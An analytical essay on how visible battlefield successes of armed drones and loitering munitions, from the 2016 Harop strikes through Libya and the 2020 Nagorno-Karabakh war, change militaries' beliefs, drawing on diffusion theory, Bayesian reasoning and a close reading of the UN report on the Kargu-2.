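# How battlefield demonstrations change military beliefs about autonomous weapons

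## Drones, loitering munitions and autonomous weapons before 2020

Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry weapons. The United States first fired a missile from one in combat in November 2001. Loitering munitions, a related weapon that circles over an area and then dives on a target and explodes, are older. For years only a few countries had either. Then, in the wars in Libya (2019–2020), Nagorno-Karabakh (2020) and Ukraine (from 2022), drones destroyed tanks, guns and air defences on camera, and officers and officials around the world watched the footage.

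From here on, "demonstration" means a use of a weapon in war that outsiders see and take as evidence of what it can do. After one visible success, how fast do opinions, orders, budgets and doctrine (the written guidance on how a force fights) change, and do they change in the right direction? A military can err by ignoring a weapon that will later be used to defeat it, or by spending heavily on one that worked only because the other side defended itself badly. Forecasters of artificial intelligence similarly have to guess how quickly a capability that one organisation has shown in public will reach everyone else.

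### The weapons and their names

Press reports tend to use "drone" for anything that flies without a pilot on board. The most useful distinction is whether the aircraft is meant to come back. Here, "armed drone" means a reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper or the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. A crew on the ground flies it over a radio or satellite link, finds a target through its cameras and releases a guided bomb or missile. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a running list by a British research and campaign group, covers only this type ("MALE" stands for medium altitude, long endurance) and excludes aircraft that are destroyed in their own attack.

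Loitering munitions are one-way attack drones that can wait in the air before striking, so an operator can launch one before knowing where the target is. The Israeli Harop can fly for more than six hours and has a range of about 200 kilometres. While it flies, its operator searches through its camera and chooses a target. Many long-range one-way attack drones instead fly to a position entered before launch, without searching for a target.

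An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera and usually steers it into the target. Manufacturers can add terminal guidance software to almost any of these weapons. The software steers the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. This helps because the radio link often fails there, when the drone drops behind terrain or comes within a jammer's range.

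### From remote control to autonomy

The word "autonomous" is harder to define. The most widely quoted definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from November 2012. The original wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted a week after its release, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" ("engage" means attack). The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has "an operator" in place of "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out the deletion, but also that the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the test stayed the same. This is a US definition, and international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional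 Research Service (2026).

The definition turns on who picks the target. To see how that works, take one small drone and one tank.

Under remote control, a pilot sees a tank, decides to attack it and steers the drone until impact. If a jammer breaks the link first, the drone crashes or drifts off. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, which probably includes ordinary FPV drones.

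With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a tank on the screen and the software keeps the drone on it, so jamming in the last seconds no longer saves the tank. This weapon is semi-autonomous. It stays in that category even if the software also searches, flags likely targets, ranks them and times the shot, as long as an operator chose that particular tank or a "specific target group". Under the directive's glossary, one formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who sends out a drone to destroy any tank of a given model has not selected a target in the directive's sense, and the weapon is autonomous.

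The Pentagon divides autonomous weapons by whether a person can stop them. With an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, software selects and attacks a target while a person watches and can break off the attack. This arrangement is usually meant for defence against salvos of incoming missiles, because people are too slow to approve every shot. With a fully autonomous weapon, a person decides where and when to switch it on, and software then selects and attacks targets with no supervisor able to step in.

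The US Department of Defense policy allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve one before formal development and three must approve it again before it reaches the troops. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming equipment. A US service that wants to copy a remote-controlled drone it has seen abroad therefore needs fewer approvals than one that wants the same drone to choose its own targets. The 2023 revision lengthened the policy from 15 to 24 pages and added a flowchart and a working group, but according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, it brought no major new limits. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence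 secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if the new version cut testing short or reduced commanders' say over the use of force.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that public debate confuses "autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons. This confusion makes it harder to learn from recent wars, because people steered most of the weapons discussed here. Crews flew the TB2s, and operators chose the Harops' targets. An FPV strike also takes more people than the footage suggests. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the number at three to six for a single drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides to strike.

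*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that used AI to identify targets and killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. These were probably the first such deaths. This seems to conflict with the CSIS statement that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but the two use different definitions. The think tank means a drone that plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, finds its target and works out how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon select and attack its targets.

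The successes that headlines attribute to autonomous weapons often belong to cheap remote-controlled ones. A foreign defence ministry that wants to repeat them therefore needs pilots, radio links and some way to counter jamming, and it may not need target-selecting software.

Newer weapons have not always been more autonomous than older ones. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that first flew in 1989, homes on radar signals, so a crew can launch it to patrol an area and dive on whichever radar it detects. If the crew has not chosen a specific radar, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the definition the Pentagon wrote in 2012. With the Harop, which the same company developed from the Harpy, a person chooses the target using a camera feed.

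### The market before autumn 2020

Israel sold the Harpy to South Korea, India and China, among others. China bought its Harpys in 1994 for around $55 million, and when it sent them back for an upgrade in 2004, the United States tried to restrict the trade out of concern for Taiwanese and American forces. At least one government therefore took loitering munitions seriously long before 2020, but most did not. Molly Campbell's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), a record of arms transfers compiled at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, dates significant international interest in them to Azerbaijan's use of them in the 2020 war, some three decades after their introduction.

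Reusable drones attracted attention sooner, at least in the country that flew them. The US Air Force first deployed a squadron of Predators, then unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, over Bosnia in 1995. They could watch one place for 24 hours straight, and they sent targeting information to fighter jets. According to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017), Congress then gave the Predator $115.8 million for the following year, up from $50 million. Congress could hardly have responded faster, but it was judging its own air force. Foreign observers always have to consider whether the results would carry over to a different military with different enemies.

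The United States armed the Predator with missiles in 2001. Other countries followed slowly. According to a 2017 paper, at least 16 countries had armed drones and 20 more were trying to develop them. Israel was the largest exporter, with over 60 percent of international transfers across three decades, but most of the drones transferred were for reconnaissance. Of the 439 transferred between 2010 and 2014, only 11 were armed. The United States had long restricted exports of its armed drones, partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal export-control arrangement created in 1987 that treats large drones like missiles. Its members apply a strong presumption against exporting any system that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.

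China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and it sold drones to governments that could not buy American ones. According to Drone Wars UK's list, Iraq received Chinese CH-4 drones at the start of 2015, satellite images showed Chinese Wing Loongs in Egypt in 2016, Jordan bought six CH-4s in 2016, and Kazakhstan has had two Wing Loongs since 2017. Jordan was reportedly unhappy with its drones and put them up for sale. By 2019, according to a US military report, Iraq had only one working CH-4. Kazakhstan seems to have bought its pair for prestige. By CNAS's count, Chinese drone sales had peaked as early as 2014. Turkey's rise as an exporter came after the 2020 wars.

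### The Harop in April 2016

Azerbaijan used a loitering munition in war four years before the 2020 victory that made such weapons famous. On 2 April 2016, four days of heavy fighting began between Armenian and Azerbaijani forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan that Armenian separatists held after a 1994 ceasefire. On 4 April, a video of an aircraft with the distinctive outline of a Harop loitering munition appeared online.

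Footage of a Harop loitering munition in the 2016 Nagorno-Karabakh fighting did not show much. *Kamikaze drone filmed in Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (Peck, 2016), a trade press report from the week of the fighting, describes the aircraft diving and disappearing behind a hill, followed by a loud explosion. Outsiders had to rely on the two sides to learn what it hit. The fullest early account is *Karabakh* (Garibov, 2016), written in May for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Armenia's defence ministry said the drone had struck a bus carrying volunteers to the front and killed seven; one of the wounded later died. Azerbaijani sources, without official confirmation, credited the Harop with six precise strikes, on targets including an artillery piece, air defence units, a gathering of soldiers and an airbase runway. The University of Southern California's Institute of Armenian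 Studies reports more than half a dozen attacks, with at least eleven Armenians believed killed in three of them, and says ground fire brought down several Harops. The accounts agree that the weapon worked at least some of the time, but observers abroad could not have calculated a hit rate from them.

The Washington Post reported Azerbaijan's use of the Harop by 5 April 2016, and specialists noticed it too. Garibov called it reportedly the first known combat use of a "kamikaze drone", and judged that in a full-scale war the Harop and Azerbaijan's other Israeli drones would be most important for suppressing Armenian air defences. He published this forecast more than four years before the 2020 war tested it.

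There is little record of action by the governments closest to the event. Armenia protested to Israel, which reportedly went on delivering drones to Azerbaijan under existing contracts. Armenia's deputy defence minister confirmed that his country had also been offered Israeli drones and had turned them down. Cost may have been part of the reason, since Azerbaijan spent $4.8 billion on its military in 2015 and Armenia spent $447 million. None of Armenia's drones could carry weapons for ground attack.

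According to the dataset's summary, the wave of interest further away came after 2020, not after 2016. This is decent evidence that buyers were unmoved, but weaker evidence about what they thought. Governments keep some arms deals secret, and a general staff could have changed its mind in 2016 without placing an order. Still, there was no rush to buy the weapon, even though it had flown since the late 1980s and had now killed people in a war between two states. The most likely explanation is that the event was hard to interpret from outside, because the clash lasted only four days, few shots were fired, and the film ended behind a hill.

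Whether the world "noticed" the Harop in 2016 depends on the measure, and later chapters need four separate ones. Published opinion is what analysts, journalists and officers write about a weapon or say in surveys, and in 2016 it changed within days. Purchases are the orders governments place and the deliveries they receive. They are stronger evidence than articles because they cost money, although Iraq's grounded CH-4s show that a delivery does not always add a usable weapon. Budgets are what a defence ministry requests, what the legislature grants, and what troops eventually receive from that money. Doctrine is the written guidance on how a force fights, together with the units and training that put it into practice.

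## Why one success changes beliefs, and how far it should

Political scientists have several explanations for why one battlefield success, such as Azerbaijan's in 2020, prompts widespread interest while another, such as the Harop's in 2016, does not. The best known is adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology or practice from its first users to others, depends mostly on how much money an innovation takes and how much a military has to reorganise to use it.

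### Money and reorganisation

The theory covers major changes in how leading militaries fight, and a new weapon alone does not count as one. The Royal Navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier, but it was committed to the battleship and at first used carrier aircraft almost entirely to spot for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they realized that a carrier could strike on its own, as a mobile airfield. Horowitz restated the theory in 2018 and counts the mobile airfield as the innovation.

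An innovation starts to spread from what Horowitz calls its demonstration point, the first time that "the potential of its full capabilities is reasonably known in the international system" because a first mover has acted. *Book Review*, a critique of the theory in the Yale Review of International Studies, quotes this definition. The demonstration point for nuclear weapons was Hiroshima. The test in New Mexico three weeks earlier would not count, because it was secret.

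Few events are as clear as Hiroshima. *How to become a first mover* (Weiss 2017), a history of how Israel and the United States developed drones, adds the category of an "intermediate demonstration point", a battlefield success that gets some attention from military decision-makers but whose consequences are too modest to make it a full demonstration point. The Harop strikes of 2016 fit that description well.

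After a demonstration point, other states can adopt the innovation, look for a way to counter it, ally with or against the state that has it, or stay neutral. Countering is common. According to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal, Horowitz found that most countries answered American carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles rather than trying to build carrier fleets. Similarly, a government that took a drone victory very seriously might buy jammers and air defences but no drones.

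The money side of the theory, "financial intensity", depends mainly on the cost of each unit, but also on whether the technology has civilian uses, because commercial demand pays for much of the development. In the nineteenth century, merchants wanted fast shipping, so dense railway networks spread around the world and no army could keep a lasting lead in railways. Stealth technology is expensive and has only military uses, so few states can copy it. When financial intensity is higher, fewer states try to adopt a technology and it spreads more slowly.

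Organisational capital is harder to measure. Horowitz describes it as a "virtual stockpile of change assets", meaning a military's ability to rework its doctrine, education and training. He estimates it from how broadly a military defines its job (judged from internal documents), how much of its budget goes to experiments, and its age, counted from the country's last regime change or last defeat in a major war. A force with a broad mission, money for experiments and a recent defeat should find change easiest.

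On this account, a state succeeds if it has both the money and the organisational capital that the innovation demands. High costs favour rich states, but the need to reorganise can favour poorer ones because large, successful militaries are often the most resistant to change. Horowitz argued in *The diffusion of military power*, the doctoral dissertation behind the book, that difficult reorganisations can shift the balance of power toward "smaller and more nimble actors".

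Horowitz chose cases that differ in financial cost and in how much reorganisation they require. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but need little reorganisation, since even a crude bomb is enormously powerful. Carrier warfare is expensive and requires a lot of reorganisation. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed, and in 2018 the Chinese navy was only starting to become competent after two decades of work. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but a group must recruit people who will kill themselves and accept losing their skills. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both old and previously successful, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. The theory implies that the first country to master an innovation keeps its lead for longer if the innovation requires a lot of reorganisation.

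The theory predicts that ownership of FPV drones will spread quickly and skill in using them slowly. The drones are cheap and use many civilian parts, so almost anyone should be able to afford them. They are harder to use well, because each strike takes three to six people and crews must constantly deal with jamming. Established forces such as the US Army should have particular trouble learning to do so. A TB2 costs far more than an FPV drone, but its crews can work much as other aircrews do, so the main barrier for an air force should be the price.

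### Unable or unwilling

Under the theory, it is hard to tell whether a state cannot adopt an innovation or does not want to. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, made this point using Horowitz's own case of suicide bombing. Horowitz had compared 233 terrorist groups, found that younger ones were more likely to adopt the tactic, and took youth as a sign of flexibility. In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli corrected what they saw as flaws in the research design and found that the case no longer supported the theory.

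Much of the dispute is about how Horowitz measured age. He subtracted the year a group was founded from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. Gilli and Gilli (2015) point out in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that a group active only in 1983 therefore has an "age" of 23, while one active only in 2005 has an age of 1. The measure mostly records when a group began. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some may have formed with suicide bombing already in mind.

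Gilli and Gilli also added a rough measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that groups facing harder targets gain more from suicide attacks. With this measure included, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations, which have little to do with tanks. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but it does not make the original result sound, because a study that leaves out motive treats groups that had no interest in suicide attacks as unable to carry them out.

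Both critics think organisation matters. In *The diffusion of drone warfare*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) reject the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily, and point to industrial, organisational and infrastructural obstacles.

The reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies makes the same complaint about states. North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies, while South Korea gave up its programme once the United States extended its nuclear protection. Military spending ranges from about 1 to 10 percent of GDP, and the theory does not explain the difference. The reviewer also warns that the argument is circular if the only sign that a military had enough organisational capital is that it adopted the innovation, because no case could then count against the theory.

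The reviewer also objects that the theory sorts states into adopters and non-adopters without regard to quantity. By that standard, the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both count as having rifles, and Kazakhstan, with its two Wing Loongs, would count as an owner of armed drones alongside the United States.

### Threats, habits and vivid examples

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by the danger that other states pose, start with states' motives. Kenneth Waltz, whose 1979 *Theory of International Politics* founded the modern version of the school, expected states to copy successful military technology quickly, partly because copying a way of fighting that has just won a war is cheaper and less risky than inventing a new one. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, adds that countries outside a war watch it carefully for methods to copy. The main historical cases in *Neorealism,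 States, and the Modern Mass Army* (Resende-Santos 2007), a realist account of military imitation, are Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which all built mass armies on European models around the start of the twentieth century.

Realism implies that the most threatened states should move first and copy whoever won. But Taliaferro (2006), writing within the realist tradition, concedes in *State building for future wars* that states often copy late and unevenly, and attributes this to differences in how well governments can extract money and manpower from their societies. This ability resembles Horowitz's capacity, although Taliaferro locates it in the state as a whole and Horowitz puts much of it in the military. Taliaferro also allows that a vulnerable state may try to counter the leader's methods with an innovation of its own.

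Realists tend to treat a state as a single actor, while organisational explanations begin with the services inside it, which have their own budgets, careers and ideas of their purpose. Horowitz borrows from this work when he asks whether an innovation disrupts a military's central task or lowers the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Militaries may resist such innovations, and scholars disagree about how that resistance ends. Barry Posen argued in the 1980s that civilian leaders alarmed by a foreign threat usually have to force a change. Stephen Rosen thought that change came from senior officers who opened a path to promotion for younger ones with new ideas.

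Services can also accept a lesson selectively. If officers from three branches of one army watch the same film of a drone destroying a tank, the armoured officers may conclude that the crew hid the tank badly, the air-defence officers that the army needs more air defence, and the drone officers that it needs more drones. Each conclusion could be correct, but each also suits the officers' own branch.

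Enthusiasm for a new method of fighting can do as much damage as resistance to it. Before the Second World War, British planners came to believe that tanks could do much of the work of infantry and artillery. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, German forces that combined all three destroyed British armoured brigades that had too little support. The political scientist Kendrick Kuo, who studied the case, argues that militaries with more commitments than resources are especially prone to such mistakes because they hope a new method will make up the difference.

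The last explanation is the way individuals remember events. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names, with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Asked which sex appeared more often, about four in five people wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Those names were easier to remember, and people took ease of memory as a sign of frequency. Similarly, a burning tank filmed from above is easier to remember than an uneventful patrol or a drone that lost its signal. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who applied psychology to foreign policy, argued in 1976 that leaders pay more attention to what happened in a past war than to why it happened. An officer who does this will remember that the side with the drones won, but may not ask what condition the loser's radars were in.

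These explanations overlap, but they differ in whom they expect to move first and in what would count against them.

| Explanation | Who should move first | What should change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity | States with money and adaptable militaries | Cheap hardware quickly, skilled use slowly | Rigid and adaptable militaries field working drone units at the same pace |
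| Copying under threat | States with dangerous neighbours | Orders and budgets, modelled on the winner | Safe states buy as fast as threatened ones with similar means |
| Organisational interest | Services whose role the weapon enlarges | Doctrine, in different directions within one country | A service that stands to lose money or status draws the same lesson as its rivals |
| Vivid examples | Whoever sees the footage | Opinions and announcements, soon after the film appears | A well-documented war without film has as much effect as a filmed one |

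Separating the effect of threat from that of capacity requires comparing states with similar budgets but different neighbours. Comparing services within one country helps separate organisational interest from both, because the services face the same enemies and draw on the same treasury. Contacts between militaries complicate these comparisons, since a state may learn from an ally's instructors rather than from the news. Horowitz found in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* that links between terrorist groups and the organisational change required for suicide bombing both influenced which groups adopted it.

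Vividness is the hardest of these to test. The jump in interest between 2016 and 2020 looks like an effect of better film, but the later war also lasted longer and produced far more evidence, so even a sober observer would have reacted more strongly to it. Judging whether a reaction was excessive requires knowing how strong it should have been.

### What one victory is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives a way to calculate how far one success should change an observer's view. It combines the probability the observer gave a claim beforehand (the "prior"), how likely the event was if the claim is true, and how likely it was if the claim is false. People most often neglect the last. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the rule.

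Suppose that a country with a small air force wins a war in which its drones destroy many tanks on film. Let H be the claim that cheap drones beat a well-defended army, and suppose that an observer gave H a probability of 0.2 before the war. If H is true, a victory like this had a probability of 0.9. If H is false the victory was still fairly likely, say 0.6, because the loser was weakly defended and would probably have lost anyway. The new probability is the share of all the ways the victory could have come about in which H is true:

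P(H given the victory) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

The victory raises the observer's belief only from 0.20 to 0.27. Now take someone who sees the same footage and thinks that the losing army was strong. For this observer the victory would have been very surprising if H were false, so 0.6 becomes 0.1:

P(H given the victory) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

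The two observers began with the same opinion of drones and reasoned equally well. They disagree only about how strong the defeated army was. Most of the argument over what a drone victory means is therefore about that army's radars, missiles, training and camouflage, which are much harder to see on film than the strikes.

Take a humbler claim: drones give a poor state useful air power. Many observers would have thought this quite likely already, so let the prior be 0.7. If the claim is true, the victory again had a probability of 0.9. If drones are of little use to a poor state, film of them destroying a column of tanks would be hard to explain, so the probability is 0.1:

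P(useful air power given the victory) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

The observer's doubt about the modest claim falls from 30 percent to about 5 percent, although the same event barely changed their belief in the bold claim.

A cautious observer can hold both opinions without contradiction. Because the bold claim implies the modest one, either both are true, only the modest one is true, or neither is. The victory affects the likelihood of each possibility very differently.

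| What is true of cheap drones | Probability before | Probability of the victory if so | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| They beat even well-defended armies | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| They are useful, but only against weak defences | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| They are of little use to a poor state | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A victory over a weak army is equally likely in the top two rows, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. The ratio of their probabilities is 2 to 5 both before and after the war. The bold claim becomes a little more probable only because the bottom row's probability has fallen nearly to zero and the other two rows share what it lost.

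More victories of the same kind therefore barely raise the probability of the bold claim. A second one moves it from 0.27 to 0.28, and no number of them can lift it above 0.29, the claim's share of the combined probability of the top two rows. An observer who repeated the first calculation, with 0.9 and 0.6 each time, would reach 0.65 after five victories. Reusing 0.6 is a mistake because it was an average over the lower two rows, and once the bottom row is nearly ruled out, the right figure is close to 0.9.

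A war against a well-defended army would be much more informative. Suppose drones would have a 0.7 probability of success in such a war if the bold claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. A success would then raise the claim's probability from 0.27 to 0.72, and a failure would lower it to 0.11.

Some battlefield lessons have held only until the other side caught up. The machine gun, as Horowitz notes, was useful to attackers when only they had it. When both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. An observer of the earlier fighting could have judged the gun's power correctly and still been wrong about what the next war would look like.

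Bayes' rule also explains why Hiroshima alone was enough to show that atomic bombs worked. If they did not, a single aircraft would have had practically no chance of destroying a city with one bomb. Drone victories have other possible explanations, such as a badly led defender or good artillery on the winning side, and each one weakens the inference that drones caused the victory.

A small change in belief can justify a large change in policy. Suppose a ministry thinks better air defences are worth buying if the bold claim has at least a 0.25 probability of being true. If the first victory raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.27, the ministry should buy them. Purchases are therefore an imperfect guide to what a government believes. A country may order a few drones to learn about them, or spend heavily on protection against a danger that its own staff think unlikely.

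### Which war gets filmed

The calculation so far treats the war as one the observer picked in advance. In practice, people hear about a war because something remarkable happened in it, and this changes how much the event should change their beliefs.

If drones are a mediocre weapon with a 10 percent chance of a spectacular success in any one war, and they are used in ten wars, the chance of at least one spectacular success is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). That success is the one people see on film. A viewer who thinks a mediocre weapon would produce such footage only one time in ten underestimates the chance by a factor of more than six.

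An example shows how much the error matters. An observer gives a 0.2 probability that the weapon is excellent, meaning it would succeed spectacularly in half of all wars, and otherwise assumes it is the mediocre one. If the observer names one war in advance and the drones triumph in it, the probability that the weapon is excellent rises to 0.56, because a triumph was five times as likely with the better weapon. If the observer learns only that there was a triumph somewhere among ten wars, the probability rises to 0.28, because an excellent weapon would almost certainly have produced one and a mediocre weapon probably would have too.

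Counting all ten wars can even reverse the conclusion. An excellent weapon should have triumphed in about five. If it triumphed in only one, an observer who knows about the other nine should put the probability that it is excellent below 1 percent, even though the film of the success is the same. The example is simplified, because real wars are not independent trials with fixed odds. Weapons also improve between wars, so a single success in the latest one may mean that the weapon has changed.

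Something similar happens within a single war. A drone carries a camera, so the side that flies it can publish only the hits. The defender has reasons to release pictures of drones it has shot down, but it rarely has film of those that crashed on their own or turned back in bad weather. Even an accurate count of published strikes doesn't show how many drones took off.

Finding the missing cases takes work, because a list of famous victories would leave out Iraq's grounded CH-4s, the drones Jordan put up for sale, and any war in which drones flew but made little difference.

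## What happened in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh

In western Libya, the same model of drone failed in 2019 and helped win a campaign in 2020. Someone who followed both years would have formed a different view of the weapon than someone who saw only the 2020 campaign, or only the footage from Nagorno-Karabakh a few months later.

### Western Libya, 2019–2020

By 2019 two main rivals were fighting over Libya. The Government of National Accord held Tripoli, with United Nations recognition and Turkish support. General Khalifa Haftar's forces held the east, with help from the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Egypt, and in April 2019 they set out to take the capital. By November observers had recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes, and the UN envoy spoke of the largest drone war in the world. Emirati pilots flew Haftar's armed drones, which were Chinese models, and Turkish crews flew the government's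 TB2s.

Turkey delivered twelve TB2s between May and July 2019, and they did badly. The Emirates had supplied Haftar's forces with the Pantsir S-1, a Russian short-range air-defence vehicle, which shot down TB2s in flight. Attacks on airfields destroyed others on the runway. Within a few months Tripoli's drone campaign had stopped. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, *International Security*, 2022) puts Tripoli's losses at 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. Haftar's side lost between a third and a half of its own.

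The campaign turned after Tripoli and Ankara signed a military cooperation agreement on 27 November 2019. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, Turkish frigates off the coast and Hawk missiles at the airports of Tripoli and Misrata ended Haftar's control of the air early in 2020. Ships could then unload howitzers, rocket launchers and armoured vehicles unhindered. The panel also reported that Turkish officers helped plan operations and that the Koral, a Turkish jamming system, neutralised Haftar's drones. According to Calcara and colleagues, the Koral also blinded his air defences.

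Tripoli's forces went on the offensive on 27 March 2020. TB2s searched for targets, long-range artillery fired on mid-twentieth-century tanks, and mobile guns and frigates kept Haftar's aircraft away from the advancing troops. Turkey had also recruited Syrian fighters, whose numbers grew from about 1,000 in January to about 15,000 over the summer. Haftar's units usually retreated in disarray, and the siege of Tripoli ended. In May Russian combat aircraft arrived to support Haftar, and the war settled into a stand-off.

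The Panel judged Turkey's technology a decisive element in Haftar's defeat. It probably was, but the TB2's contribution can't be separated from that of the jammers, frigates, artillery, advisers and infantry, which all arrived within a few months of one another. The drones were not enough on their own, since Tripoli had them for about half a year before most of the other help came and could not break the siege.

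### The Kargu-2 passage

The Panel's 548-page report is known mainly for one paragraph, about the pursuit of Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The Panel wrote that they had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. According to the Panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

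The press picked this up two months later. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quoted Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, who wrote that such an event would open "a new chapter in autonomous weapons". Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* suggested March 2020 as the date. It was natural to infer that a machine had chosen people and attacked them, because the Panel had used the words "lethal autonomous weapons", written of retreating soldiers under attack, and described weapons that needed no contact with an operator.

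The Panel didn't quite write that, because its sentence joins armed drones and autonomous weapons with an "or" and so doesn't establish which of them attacked which convoy. "Programmed" describes how the weapon was set up, and KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, reported that the Kargu-2 can also fly under manual control. In its account of the campaign, the Panel named no specific Kargu-2 attack or victim. It recorded that the weapon's transfer to Libya was identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the date in the press. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an analysis from the law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, calls the episode a "possible use" and notes that the Panel did not say for certain that anyone had been killed.

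Some readers took the Panel's next paragraph to report deaths. The technology site The Verge quoted the Panel as writing that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the harassment, and the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, reprints the article in its casebook. In the Panel's report, the preceding sentence is about Pantsir missile systems, and the sentence about casualties continues "even when used in a passive electro-optical role". Soldiers can't be used in that role, so the casualties were air-defence vehicles.

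STM also denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported in 2021. This is weak evidence, because UN investigators had just named the company in a report on embargo violations, which gave it good reason to deny the capability. A stronger reason for doubt is technical, since a munition that needs no data link in flight may search for its own target or may only have terminal guidance. The Panel's word "find" implies that the munition searches for its own target, but the Panel's account of the fighting contains no evidence of this.

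The Panel's list of weapons transferred to Tripoli's side also includes an Israeli Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2. Depending on how its crew used it, the Harpy may already have operated in Libya as an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, but it made no headlines. People were alarmed by the combination of image-recognition software and human targets, and the swarm attack near Bakhmut some four years later is the better candidate for the first use of that combination. Whatever the Kargu-2 did in Libya, nobody has published how many flew or how many hit, so a foreign staff officer could learn nothing from the episode about how well such weapons work.

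### The drones in Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh on 27 September 2020. The war lasted 44 days and ended on 10 November with a Russian-brokered truce under which the Armenians lost much of the territory they had held. Azerbaijan and Armenia had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan, with its gas revenue, was spending $2.2 billion a year and Armenia $638 million.

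Azerbaijan had bought Israeli loitering munitions (about 50 Harops, 80 of the smaller Orbiter 1K and 100 SkyStrikers) and had recently added TB2 drones from Turkey. The Armenians had small reconnaissance drones and an air defence that looked large on paper, but most of it dated from the 1960s and 1970s. According to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, published a month after the truce, TB2s flew too high for the older Armenian missiles to reach, even when crews could detect such a small aircraft.

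The Armenians' one good air-defence system was the Tor, a Russian short-range missile vehicle. Eado Hecht, an Israeli military analyst, thinks they had only about six. In *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (2022), he attributes their complacency partly to a four-day clash in July 2020, after which an Armenian general boasted that the army had destroyed more than a dozen Israeli strike drones within days. Azerbaijan's only change to its drone force between July and September was to add the TB2, which can fire on targets up to 8 kilometres away and so can stay out of range of ordinary anti-aircraft guns.

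Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian air defences first. It flew old Soviet An-2 biplanes, fitted with remote controls, to the front as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they gave away their positions, and loitering munitions and radar-seeking missiles hit the radars. Turkish jammers blinded many of the rest. TB2s could then circle over the Armenian rear, attack with small guided munitions and pass coordinates to the artillery. In one case, operators watched a Tor from a safe distance, waited until its crew had folded the antenna and driven it into a garage, and then sent in several loitering munitions.

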